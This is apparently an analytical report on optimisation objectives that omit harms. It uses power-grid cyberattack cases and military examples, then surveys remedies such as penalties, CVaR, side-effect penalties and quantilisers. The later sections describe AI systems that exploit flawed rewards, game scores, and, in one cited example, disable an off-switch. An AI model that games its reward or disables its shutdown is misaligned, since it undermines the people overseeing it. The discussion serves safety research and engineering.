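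In the New England results, protection against an 8% change with IMMUNE costs $1,130 an hour, or about $9.9 million a year if demand stayed at the test level. If it prevents one blackout every 50 years, it pays for itself when that blackout would have cost more than about $500 million. If it prevents one every 500 years, the break-even cost rises to about $5 billion. Protection against a 5% change costs only $75 an hour, or about $660,000 a year, so the break-even cost is about $33 million if it prevents one blackout every 50 years. The case for guarding against smaller attacks is therefore much stronger, provided they would otherwise cause a blackout.

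Chu and colleagues propose paying for resilience only after detecting an attack. Until detection software finds signs of manipulation, the operator uses ordinary dispatch with N-1 rules for frequency. Once an attack is detected, the operator checks whether the grid would remain stable under the current dispatch. If not, the operator switches to a more expensive dispatch that holds back some wind power, so that wind farms can quickly raise or lower their output to dampen swings in frequency. This dispatch stays in place until the operator can isolate the attack.

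In one simulation, this raised operating costs by 16.7%, from £68,730 to £80,210. That is much more than the 2.7% for IMMUNE, but the grid operator pays the extra cost only during an attack. If both figures applied to the same grid, paying only when an attack is detected would be cheaper unless the grid was under attack for more than about 60 days a year.

The two methods deal with different attacks, however. Chu and colleagues consider attackers who keep adjusting demand so that frequency swings grow over time, which gives the operator a chance to respond. In the attack Soltan and colleagues study, a single jump in demand can overload a line within seconds. Detection cannot prevent that overload, but it may help the operator correct it if the line can tolerate the extra flow for a few minutes.

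The detection approach also depends on good information. Chu and colleagues allow for errors in estimating the attack, and the operator can assume the worst case if no estimate is available. But if the detector misses the attack, the grid stays at its ordinary setting. Chu and colleagues also assume that no power station fails during the attack.

An operator could combine the two approaches, paying a small constant cost to withstand modest jumps in demand and relying on detection for slower attacks. To decide how much constant protection to buy, the operator would still need to estimate how often attacks happen. Past records are a poor guide to that, because attackers may take more interest in a grid if they learn it keeps little in reserve.

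## How efficiency gains open more ways into the grid

A load-altering attack needs a large number of appliances that respond to remote commands. Companies are connecting solar inverters, batteries, car chargers and heat pumps to remote platforms, often to lower energy bills or maintenance costs. Planners can estimate each saving, but the added cyber exposure is much harder to price, so they tend to leave it out of the objective. Recorded attacks have done far less damage than the worst scenarios, and the main concern is how many devices one break-in could reach.

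### Why an optimiser benefits from more connections

Each device that an optimiser can control adds a decision variable, which can't make the best achievable score worse because the optimiser can always leave the device alone. More frequent control can't make it worse either, because a system that can change a battery's setting every 15 minutes can do everything a once-a-day system can. If the objective covers only energy costs, any extra connection that saves more than it costs to install looks worthwhile.

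Suppose a company runs a platform that charges home batteries when power is cheap and discharges them when it is expensive. Each battery saves €60 a year and costs €10 a year to connect, so 100,000 batteries save a net €5 million. If each can supply 5 kilowatts, whoever controls the platform controls 500 MW, but the calculation leaves this out. The platform sends each battery a new setting every 15 minutes, which adds up to 9.6 million commands a day. Nobody can check that many, so the batteries have to accept them automatically.

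Real estimates have the same gap. SolarPower Europe's *New report* (2025), a press release from the solar industry's association, says a digital, flexible and electrified energy system would save the EU about €160 billion a year by 2040. Only part of that would come from remote control. The press release also rates 14 areas of cyber risk, three of them as critical, but these ratings are not in euros, so they cannot be subtracted from the savings.

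Buyers face a similar choice over equipment. Chinese inverters are usually the cheapest. According to the International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), choosing a supplier from outside the countries the EU considers high-risk adds just under 2% to the cost of a large solar farm and about 20% to the cost of some household systems. A buyer who minimises only cost will choose the cheapest inverter even when the difference is small.

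The EU has responded with a constraint. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) reports that, from November 2026, grid-connected projects with EU funding cannot use inverters from high-risk countries. But country of origin is only a proxy for security. In 2025, the security company Forescout disclosed 46 flaws in inverters from three manufacturers, one of them German.

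### From sensor to command

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. It measures its own output and the local voltage, then uploads the readings to the manufacturer's cloud service. Software there combines the readings with prices and forecasts to calculate a setting for each device, and sends it back as a command that the inverter carries out. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, points out that grid operators traditionally had dedicated links to a few large generators, but solar systems often communicate over the public internet.

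Several companies can send commands along this chain. SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), written by the consultancy DNV, describes who usually has access to solar systems smaller than 1 MW.

| Who has access | Reason | Typical access |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter manufacturer | Updates, security fixes and fault-finding | Full control, including software updates |
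| Installer | Setting up and repairing the system | Control of the systems it installed |
| Virtual power plant operator | Running many small systems as one large plant | Control of output |
| Smart-home service | Managing a household's energy use | Often full control |

Each company has a legitimate reason for its access, and removing that access would have drawbacks. Without the manufacturer's updates, for example, security flaws would go unfixed for longer. But an attacker who breaks into any of these companies may gain the same control that the company has, and the manufacturer's access covers the most devices.

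DNV assumes that each manufacturer can reach 70% of the inverters it has shipped to Europe. It says seven manufacturers could then each control more than 10 gigawatts (GW), although by the shipments it lists, only six could. The 70% figure is probably too high for large solar farms, where manufacturers usually lose direct access once the site is running.

DNV's simulations suggest that a targeted compromise of 3 GW, equivalent to 600,000 rooftop systems of 5 kW each, could significantly affect Europe's grid. DW quotes a higher threshold for major disruption, roughly 10 GW.

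Losing 3 GW of supply might do little harm by itself. When two French nuclear reactors stopped at the same moment in 2023, the grid lost 2.66 GW, but its frequency fell only from 50 hertz to about 49.88, well above the level at which the grid automatically cuts off customers. DNV is more concerned that manipulated inverters could cause sudden voltage swings, which might make protective equipment disconnect other generators. It does not know how well existing controls would cope, and it has kept the detailed results confidential.

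### Why savings add up and security may not

The savings from two connected batteries are roughly the sum of the savings from each, but their effects on security don't always add. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) reviews a family of models called Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited resources among several contests. Suppose the contests are a system's entry points. The defender puts resources x꜀ into entry point c, the attacker puts in y꜀, and the defender holds the entry point if x꜀ ≥ y꜀.

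An additive objective gives the defender the total value of the entry points it holds, so losing one of ten equally valuable entry points removes a tenth of the total. A weakest-link objective gives the defender 1 if it holds every entry point and 0 otherwise.

Let X be the defender's average total resources, Y the attacker's and n the number of entry points. If both sides play as well as possible and X is at least Y, the defender keeps an average share of

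1 − Y/(2X)

under the additive objective, however many entry points there are. Under the weakest-link objective, the chance that the whole system stays secure is

1 − nY/(2X) if X ≥ nY, and X/(2nY) otherwise.

The defender has to protect every entry point equally, while the attacker can pick one at random and use all its resources there. Having n entry points therefore has the same effect as multiplying the attacker's resources by n. The table shows the results for a defender with ten times the attacker's resources.

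| Entry points | Average share kept (additive) | Chance of staying secure (weakest link) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 25% |

To stay 95% secure with ten entry points, the defender would need 100 times the attacker's resources instead of ten.

Now suppose each connection saves €1 million a year, and a break-in costs €50 million. A planner who counts only savings will approve all ten connections, for a total of €10 million. But if an attack is certain every year, the 50% chance of a break-in costs an average of €25 million. Each connection adds five percentage points to that chance, or €2.5 million in expected losses, which is more than it saves. If the chance of an attack is only 20% a year, each connection adds just €0.5 million, so all ten are worth having, and they break even when the chance reaches 40%.

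A real grid lies somewhere between the cases the two objectives describe. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that one misconfigured inverter is unlikely to have much effect on the grid, but a large number could. The additive form is a reasonable description if every house has its own separate system, because a break-in at one house reaches only that house. But if 100,000 houses share a platform, one break-in there can reach them all.

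The weakest-link formula therefore depends on the number of ways into the shared platform, not the number of houses. Connecting another house puts more power at stake, and giving another company access adds a way in. A planner who looks at one device at a time will miss both effects, because one house's 5 kilowatts are harmless.

Some networks are easier to defend than either form. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who needs only one working path from a source to a destination, so the attacker has to block every path. A town with several independent power supplies is in a similar position.

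### Attacks in Ukraine and Poland

In 2015, attackers got into the digital tools that Ukrainian operators used to run the power system. They cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people in midwinter, according to pv magazine's *Managing cyber risks in the era of decentralized energy* (2026). The attack showed that someone who takes over a grid's remote controls can cause a blackout without using household devices. Remote control saves grid companies from sending staff to every substation, so efficiency was probably one reason the operators used it, though this is an inference. There is no sign that optimisation software was involved.

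On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 small wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, compares the attack to arson because its purpose was purely destructive. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. The Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

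Companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at many facilities, so the attackers may have used a login from one site to enter others. CERT Polska could not confirm that they did, because the attackers had erased much of the evidence.

The same campaign included an attack on a smaller heat plant, which CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August. The attackers stopped a steam turbine, but staff responded quickly and none of the 50,000 residents lost heating. The attackers got in through a private mobile network that was misconfigured to let any device contact any other. CERT Polska's surveys suggested that this mistake was common in Poland.

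The substations that link wind and solar farms to the grid usually have no staff on site, and companies operate and maintain them remotely, presumably in part to save money. But CERT Polska traces the attacks to weak security, not to any system optimising the farms' output.

### Flaws in remotely managed devices

*AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (pv magazine, April 2026) reported that the security company Jakkaru had found a serious flaw in small inverters from the Chinese manufacturer AP Systems. An attacker could have switched off about 100,000 of them at once over the internet. AP Systems fixed the flaw after Jakkaru reported it. Jakkaru's managing director estimated that the break-in took an hour with AI and would have taken about three days without it.

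If each inverter supplied 800 watts, a typical figure for plug-in solar panels, all 100,000 would supply 80 MW. That is less than 3% of DNV's 3 GW threshold. The inverters were sending operating data to a cloud service, so they were connected at least partly for monitoring. Any role for optimisation is again an inference.

Attackers have already reached similar equipment. pv magazine's *Solar inverters can detect cyberattacks but no one sees the signal* (2026) describes two cases from 2024. In one, intruders took over about 800 solar monitoring devices in Japan. In the other, intruders got into the monitoring dashboards of 22 clients of a Lithuanian energy company. In both cases, the connection existed for monitoring. According to DW, no one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

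The danger may be greatest at sites with the least professional support. Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026) reports a warning from SektorCERT, the cybersecurity centre for Denmark's critical sectors, that small private solar installations are particularly exposed.

The closest real event to a load-altering attack involved supermarket refrigerators. In October 2026, attackers remotely forced refrigeration systems to defrost in 150 Intermarché and 80 Carrefour stores across France, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. A second wave in November reached at least nine European countries. The attacks spoiled food and did not cut power, but the attackers had taken control of electrical equipment in hundreds of buildings.

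The reasons for these connections are better documented. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* explains that European law requires supermarkets to keep timed temperature records and install alarms, and that remote maintenance saves money. Supermarkets therefore had food safety as well as efficiency reasons to connect the equipment. At the Swedish chain ICA, all 23 affected stores had connected their equipment outside the company's centrally managed network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

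### How large a catastrophic attack would have to be

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026) that a cyberattack on the US grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

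A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days. A ten-thousandth of that is 70,000 person-days, or 280,000 people without power for six hours. The 2015 Ukrainian blackout was roughly this size.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle to the larger attack. The main limit is organisational, because the attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or even hundreds of targets. Shared platforms could weaken this limit by letting attackers reach many targets through one break-in. But an attacker who switched off a million inverters would still have to stop operators from restoring power for a week, which is probably harder. Platforms therefore seem more likely to make short, widespread disruption easier than to make the $100 billion attack easy.

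AI could also help attackers coordinate, as the hundreds of agents that cooperated against Hugging Face showed. GovAI argues that an AI system that let less skilled attackers cause $100 billion in damage through a grid attack would probably be more dangerous in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but the prospect of retaliation discourages them outside a war. GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier and a more useful threshold for triggering precautions. If damage grows in proportion, an attack of that size would leave about 10 million people without power for a week.

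### How connections and AI help defenders

SolarPower Europe, an industry group, argues that a grid with millions of small generators is safer because it has fewer targets whose loss would be a disaster. The group has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for physical attacks and for break-ins at single sites. It is weaker when one company can control a large share of the generators. Solar panels also don't automatically keep a house supplied in a blackout. European standards require inverters to disconnect when the grid fails, so the household needs extra equipment to keep using its own power.

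Monitoring can stop an attack before it does damage. At the large Polish heat plant, detection software blocked the program meant to destroy the company's data. In May 2023, attackers targeted 22 Danish energy companies, and SektorCERT's sensor network showed that the intrusions were part of one coordinated attack. The quick response prevented widespread disruption.

Inverters may be able to detect tampering themselves. Charalambos Konstantinou, a researcher at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, told pv magazine that his group's method had detected altered software on a commercial microinverter with 97% accuracy, and that later work had reached 100%. Operators cannot use it yet because current communication standards have no way to send them the result. Small error rates also matter when many inverters are checked. If 3% of checks gave a false alarm, checking 100,000 healthy inverters once would produce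 3,000 false alarms.

Optimisation can make a grid more secure. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) tested several uses of AI in a power system model. Using AI to shift customers' demand to other times strengthened energy security. They found no evidence that AI on the grid's side of the meter did the same, though they thought their method might have missed a benefit, and combining several uses did not always help. Shifting demand away from busy periods can restore some of the safety margin that least-cost dispatch uses up, but it requires remote control of the same devices that an attacker would want to control.

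The US Department of Energy is also paying for AI that helps operators find intruders and keep a grid running during a break-in. Its *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes the programme, which includes work on protecting the AI tools themselves, since they can become targets.

The harm from a lost connection depends partly on whether the equipment can run without it. In 2022, an attack on a satellite network cut off remote monitoring and control of thousands of wind turbines in central Europe, but the turbines kept generating power automatically. When attackers later hit Nordex and Deutsche Windtechnik, two companies that service wind turbines, remote connections to the turbines were cut at once. Those turbines could also keep running, because other companies operated them.

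## Changing the objective to cover what was missed

How to repair an incomplete objective depends on what its designers know. If they can name the omitted harm and predict it, they can add a penalty, a constraint or a priority rule. If the harm is rare but enormous, they also need to change how the objective adds up losses, because averaging can make a rare disaster look minor. Researchers have developed general forms of caution for harms nobody has thought of, and some work fairly well in games and small simulations. But these methods give little protection against a rival's retaliation or a grid's exposure to attack unless the system's model of the world already includes the rival or the attacker.

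### Penalties

A weighted penalty puts a price on the harm. The system minimises

f(x) + λ × h(x),

where f is the original cost, h is the predicted harm and λ is the price of one unit of harm, as in the delivery planner's score. The designer needs a way to predict h and a defensible value for λ.

A system that is penalised for a harm will still cause it whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. In the dispatch example, a city replaces power from a large local plant at $50 per megawatt-hour with power from a distant one at $20. Suppose the operator wants to keep 10 MW of the 100 MW line free, and adds a penalty of $40 an hour for each megawatt above 90. Each megawatt sent over the line saves only $30 an hour, so the optimiser leaves the last 10 MW free. If the local plant's price rises to $70, each megawatt saves $50 an hour, and the optimiser fills the line despite the penalty.

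This can be the right result, because a penalty is meant to let a large gain outweigh a small harm. It is a mistake if the designer set the penalty with only small gains in mind. In the interceptor example, striking the launchers prevents a loss of 6 in the engagement but raises the risk of a wider war by four percentage points. If the objective counts a war as a loss of 1,000, the added risk counts as an expected loss of 40, so the system does not strike. In an attack ten times as large, striking would prevent a loss of 60 and the added risk would still count as 40, so the system would strike.

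### Constraints and the prices they imply

A constraint sets a limit, H, that no gain can outweigh:

minimise f(x) subject to h(x) ≤ H.

A 90 MW cap on the line would hold no matter how much the local plant charged. The cap still has an implied price, called the shadow price, which is how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. This is $30 an hour per megawatt when the local plant charges $50, and $50 when the plant charges $70. A constraint therefore works like a penalty that always rises just high enough to keep the system within the limit.

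Software can use feedback to set the size of this penalty. *IR³* (2026) describes a method for correcting language models that have learned to exploit flaws in their reward. One version sets a ceiling on the exploitation, then raises a penalty when the model exceeds the ceiling and lowers it when the model falls back below.

Designers can use the implied price to check whether a limit is reasonable. In the original attack, a ban on striking launchers makes sense if a wider war would cost at least 150. In the attack ten times as large, it makes sense only if a war would cost at least 1,500. A government that is sure a war would cost more than the relevant minimum can keep the ban without estimating the exact cost.

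The main weakness of a constraint is its rigidity. If the large local plant broke down, the city would be 30 MW short under the 90 MW cap, but only 20 MW short if it used the whole line. The cap would worsen a blackout that was already certain in order to guard against another that might not happen. Very tight limits may also rule out every option, as SAFE's did in one of the New England tests.

### Strict priorities

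Under a strict order of priorities, the system first minimises the harm. It uses the original objective only to choose among options that tie for the least harm, so it never accepts more harm in exchange for a gain on that objective.

The drawback is that a tiny difference in harm outweighs everything else. If intercepting the missiles carries a 1% risk of a wider war and letting them all land carries a 0.9% risk, the system lets them land. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but that turns the priority back into a constraint.

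### When the system mispredicts the harm

Penalties, constraints and priorities all rely on predicting the harm. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that prediction is wrong in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. In their simulations, a robot's control software proposes several movements and a second program predicts the result of each. The robot carries out the movement with the best score, which weights safety and progress on the task equally.

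The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions. The program could then choose an unsafe movement either because the movement's progress outweighed a predicted safety violation or because the program failed to predict the violation.

A safety-first rule prevents accepted violations by rejecting every movement that the program predicts will be unsafe. It cannot prevent the missed ones, and searching more candidate movements produces more of them. In a test with errors in the predicted positions of objects, the rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times when it had 5 candidates per decision and 161 times when it had 75 candidates for the same decisions.

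Changing the weights did not reliably help either. In one group of human-safety tasks, new weights cut the share of runs with a violation from 12% to 4%. But when the predictions made the robot's arm respond too weakly, new weights led to more violations and fewer safely completed tasks.

An escalation penalty has the same weakness. If the system's model predicts no retaliation after any strike, a filter that rejects strikes expected to provoke retaliation will reject none, and no value of the penalty weight λ will change how the strikes are ranked.

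### Rare, large losses

Even with accurate predictions, an objective can hide the risk of disaster by the way it combines losses. Expected loss treats a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 the same as a certain loss of 1.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives more weight to disasters. It is the average loss in the worst fraction *t* of cases, such as the worst 5%. For a decision x with an uncertain loss L(x), it equals

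min over c of [c + E[max(L(x) − c, 0)] / t],

where E means the expected value. The best c is the loss at which the worst cases begin, and the second term is the average amount by which losses in those cases exceed it. If *t* is 100%, CVaR is simply the expected loss. As *t* shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case.

Robust optimisation does not use probabilities. The designer states a range of conditions, U, and the system chooses the decision that does best under the worst of them:

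min over x of (max over u in U of L(x, u)).

Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, show that choosing a design by its expected loss can give a different answer from choosing by its worst case. Their example is a community power system that faces three possible blackouts. A moderate one has a 10% chance and leaves 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand unserved, a large one has a 5% chance and leaves 20 MWh, and a severe one has a 0.1% chance and leaves 1,000 MWh. Design 1 prevents the moderate blackout and design 2 prevents the severe one. The table also includes the CVaR, calculated from the same figures.

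| Design | Expected loss (MWh) | Average of worst 5% of cases (MWh) | Worst case (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 | 39.6 | 1,000 |
| Design 1 (prevents moderate blackout) | 2.0 | 39.6 | 1,000 |
| Design 2 (prevents severe blackout) | 2.5 | 20 | 20 |

Design 1 has the lower expected loss, because preventing the moderate blackout saves 1.5 MWh on average, while preventing the severe one saves 1 MWh. Design 2 is far better in the worst case and also has the lower CVaR. Design 1 does not reduce CVaR, because the moderate blackout is too mild to be among the worst 5% of cases.

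The result depends on *t*. Over the worst 10% of cases, the average is 20 for design 1 and 17.5 for design 2. Over the worst 15%, it is 13.3 for design 1 and 16.7 for design 2, so the ranking reverses. The mathematics does not determine which percentage a utility should use.

The result also depends on the probabilities. If the severe blackout had a 0.2% chance instead of 0.1%, design 2 would have the lower expected loss as well. Historical records would rarely be enough to distinguish those two probabilities, and an attacker could make either estimate wrong.

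Eisenberg and Alderson point out that analysts often ignore events below some probability to keep the work manageable. An analyst who ignored everything with a probability of 0.1% or less would drop the severe blackout. CVaR does not solve this, because calculating it requires a list of every possible state with its probability and loss. Eisenberg and Alderson consider making such a list infeasible for a complex system.

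### Worst cases in the grid and in war

Robust optimisation suits the grid fairly well, because engineers can put limits on what an attacker can do. SAFE and IMMUNE are robust methods whose cost in simulations is modest, but they protect only against changes in demand within the assumed range. Eisenberg and Alderson note that a slight change in the number of components an attacker can disable may completely change which components are critical.

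Worst-case reasoning works less well in the interceptor example. Suppose a wider war adds 1,000 to the loss, and treat the expected loss in the engagement as certain. Either option could lead to a war, so the worst case is 1,010 for intercepting the missiles and 1,004 for also striking the launchers. Robust optimisation picks the strike because it doesn't account for the strike making a war five times as likely.

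CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is 210 for interception alone and 1,004 for the strike, so minimising it strongly favours interception alone. But calculating CVaR requires the probabilities that nobody can estimate well. A robust method could also favour interception alone if its range of rival responses depended on the option, for instance if analysts judged that only the strike could lead to war. They would have to make that judgement before running the optimiser.

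### Penalties for side effects

If nobody can name the omitted harm, a designer can penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the system a reward of

r − β × d(s, b),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the system acts, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart the two states are and β sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a constraint because useful tasks often require some irreversible change. A system that must never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette.

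A poor choice of baseline creates new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has an incentive to stop people from changing anything. In one test, it kept a diner from eating a dish of sushi by taking it off a conveyor belt. If the baseline is what would have happened without the system, the system may undo its own good work. In another test, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be broken. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

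Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss of options:

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0).

The sum covers all N possible states z, and R(s; z) measures how easily the system can get from s to z. Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the penalty is high. The penalty is much lower if the system pushes the box to a spot from which it can retrieve it.

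This combination worked well in all three main test worlds. But the researchers chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the true objective, and a real designer would not have the true objective to test against. The exact calculation also covers every pair of states, and a grid with 30 lines, each in or out of service, has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs.

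A related method, attainable utility preservation, needs much less calculation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the system some auxiliary goals and penalise any change in how well it could achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the system could do on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a factory machine makes many goals harder to achieve, and these probably include whatever the owners really want. In the original small test worlds, as few as five random goals were enough.

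*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. In one task, the penalty cut side effects to 39% of their usual level, and the agent earned slightly more reward than one without the penalty. In another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. Raising the penalty made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving.

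Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language models. Several small models rate each action that a stronger model is considering, and the penalty is the total difference between those ratings and the ratings of a safe default action. The program adjusts the weight of the penalty after every step:

λ(next) = λ(now) + η × (loss − α),

where the loss measures any harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment.

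They tested this in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which people have labelled the unethical choices. In one game, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without the penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of harm, which is usually easier than choosing a value for λ.

The method has to observe harm to learn from it, and Overman and Bayati accept that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. With the settings in that test, each step without a violation lowers the penalty weight λ by 0.01, so a weight of 0.57 would fall to zero after 57 such steps. On a power grid, years without a blackout would steadily remove the penalty, much as they encourage operators to use up spare capacity.

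Newer benchmarks for AI agents use standards other than distance from a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 201 tasks to check whether the user authorised every change an agent made. *ClashBench* (2026) checks whether an agent succeeded by interfering with other useful work on the same machine. Authorisation is a clearer standard than distance, but it would not rule out a strike that a commander had approved without considering how the rival would respond.

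### Side-effect penalties, retaliation and exposure

A side-effect penalty can cover a rival's retaliation only if the system's model predicts it. The penalty compares the predicted results of a strike with those of doing nothing. If the model predicts that the rival will answer a strike with missiles, the damage from those missiles counts as a side effect and the penalty is large. If the model assumes the rival's behaviour won't change, the penalty covers only the strike's direct effects, which may be the same for a launcher near the front line and one deep in the rival's territory.

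The penalty does not count the retaliation once it has happened, because by then it is part of the baseline for the next decision. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli chose this kind of baseline partly to allow for the responses of other agents, such as people. This is sensible in a factory, where the system has no reason to obstruct the staff, but in a war it means the system can count the rival's response only in advance.

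The system also has to look far enough ahead. In one of their examples, an agent can disable its off-switch at either of two steps. If the penalty is calculated only one step ahead, disabling the switch at the first step seems to change little, because the agent could still do so at the second. With the settings in their experiments, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being switched off. The version that passed all their tests looked nine steps ahead, but a rival may wait much longer.

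Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver did nothing, the car would crash, so the method does not penalise spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, it would not penalise a missile-defence system for damaging a base that the incoming missiles would have destroyed anyway.

Exposure to attack is even harder to cover. Connecting a home battery to a remote platform changes almost nothing that day, and the platform can disconnect it again, so relative reachability would assign little or no penalty. Attainable utility preservation might do slightly better, because it penalises gains in the system's abilities as well as losses. A platform that adds 100,000 batteries gains control of 500 MW, which would help it achieve many other goals, and an attacker who took over the platform would gain the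 same control. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. But the penalty would be the same for a well-protected platform and one with a stolen password.

Lost safety margin has the opposite problem, because it looks easy to restore. An operator who has filled a line can reduce the flow within minutes, and attainable utility preservation penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. But a load-altering attack can overload the line within seconds. The model would have to include the attack to penalise a full line enough, and a designer who had thought of the attack could add a constraint instead.

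### Treating the written objective as evidence

The methods so far take the written objective as given and add something to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), in which the system treats the written objective as evidence of what its designers want. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(true objective | written objective) ∝ P(written objective | true objective) × P(true objective).

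According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the key assumption is that designers tend to choose an objective that produces good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Several candidates for the true objective may fit the written one equally well in that environment but conflict elsewhere. The system can then avoid situations where they conflict.

Suppose designers write the delivery planner's objective for a city where every road is equally safe. Minimising travel time works perfectly there whether the designers would accept a two-minute delay to avoid a unit of crash risk or no delay at all, so the written objective does not show which is true. In a new city, the planner faces the original choice between the main road (23 minutes, risk 1) and the back road (21 minutes, risk 3).

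| Minutes of delay worth accepting per unit of risk | Main road's true cost | Back road's true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 21 |
| 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Average | 24 | 24 |

If both possibilities are equally likely, the two roads have the same average cost. A cautious planner picks the main road, because its cost is at most 25, while the back road's could be 27. The planner could also ask the designers how much they care about crashes. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version that queries people about situations where the true reward is very uncertain, and reports that the original experiments found less exploitation of flawed rewards.

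The method can't account for a harm that is missing from every objective on its list. If all of them ignore crash risk, the planner has no basis for avoiding the back road. Krakovna and colleagues add that the method also fails if the written objective was already wrong in the environment it was written for.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar caution to language-model systems that generate many answers and choose the one with the highest estimated score. It lowers an answer's score when the estimate is uncertain, so that an unusual answer isn't chosen just because the scoring model overrated it.

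This approach has some promise in defence. If designers tested a weapon-assignment system only on incoming missiles, a strike on foreign soil would be unfamiliar, and the system could refer it to a commander. The list of possible objectives would have to include escalation, but the system would not need an estimate of how much harm a war would do.

The method is less useful for the grid, where the dangerous situation looks familiar. Designers of least-cost dispatch have seen the objective perform well on thousands of days when lines ran close to their limits, so the method would produce little uncertainty about the objective until an attacker acted.

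### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantiliser limits the damage from a bad objective by optimising less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer supplies a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human operator might take. The system ranks them by the written objective and picks one at random from the best fraction, *q*, so a 0.1-quantiliser picks from the best 10%.

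If D(a) is the probability of action a under ordinary behaviour, a quantiliser chooses it with a probability of at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is never negative. The quantiliser's expected harm is then at most

Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm.

This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Suppose each ordinary decision by a grid operator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout that costs $1 billion. The expected harm is $1,000 per decision, and a 0.1-quantiliser would raise it to at most $10,000. A full optimiser has no such limit, because it may choose the disastrous action every time.

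The bound helps little if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous. If commanders' ordinary decisions in a crisis carry a 1% risk of a wider war, a 0.1-quantiliser could raise the risk to 10%, and a 0.01-quantiliser would have no useful guarantee.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much good the written objective can leave out. Otherwise, ordinary behaviour might look acceptable only because huge unlisted benefits offset huge unlisted harms, and the quantiliser might select only the harmful actions. If instead the unlisted harm is limited but the unlisted good is not, either plain imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

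Carey also trained quantilisers on human demonstrations of three tasks, each with a flawed score. Full optimisers exploited the score in all three. In one, a simulated one-legged robot that earned points for leaning forward fell over. The quantilisers did better than the optimisers in every task. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantiliser was clearly better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

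Recent tests of similar methods show modest gains. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that true quality first rises and then falls as a system picks the highest-scoring answer from a larger and larger set, an example of Goodhart's law. Hedging against errors in the score reduced the decline.

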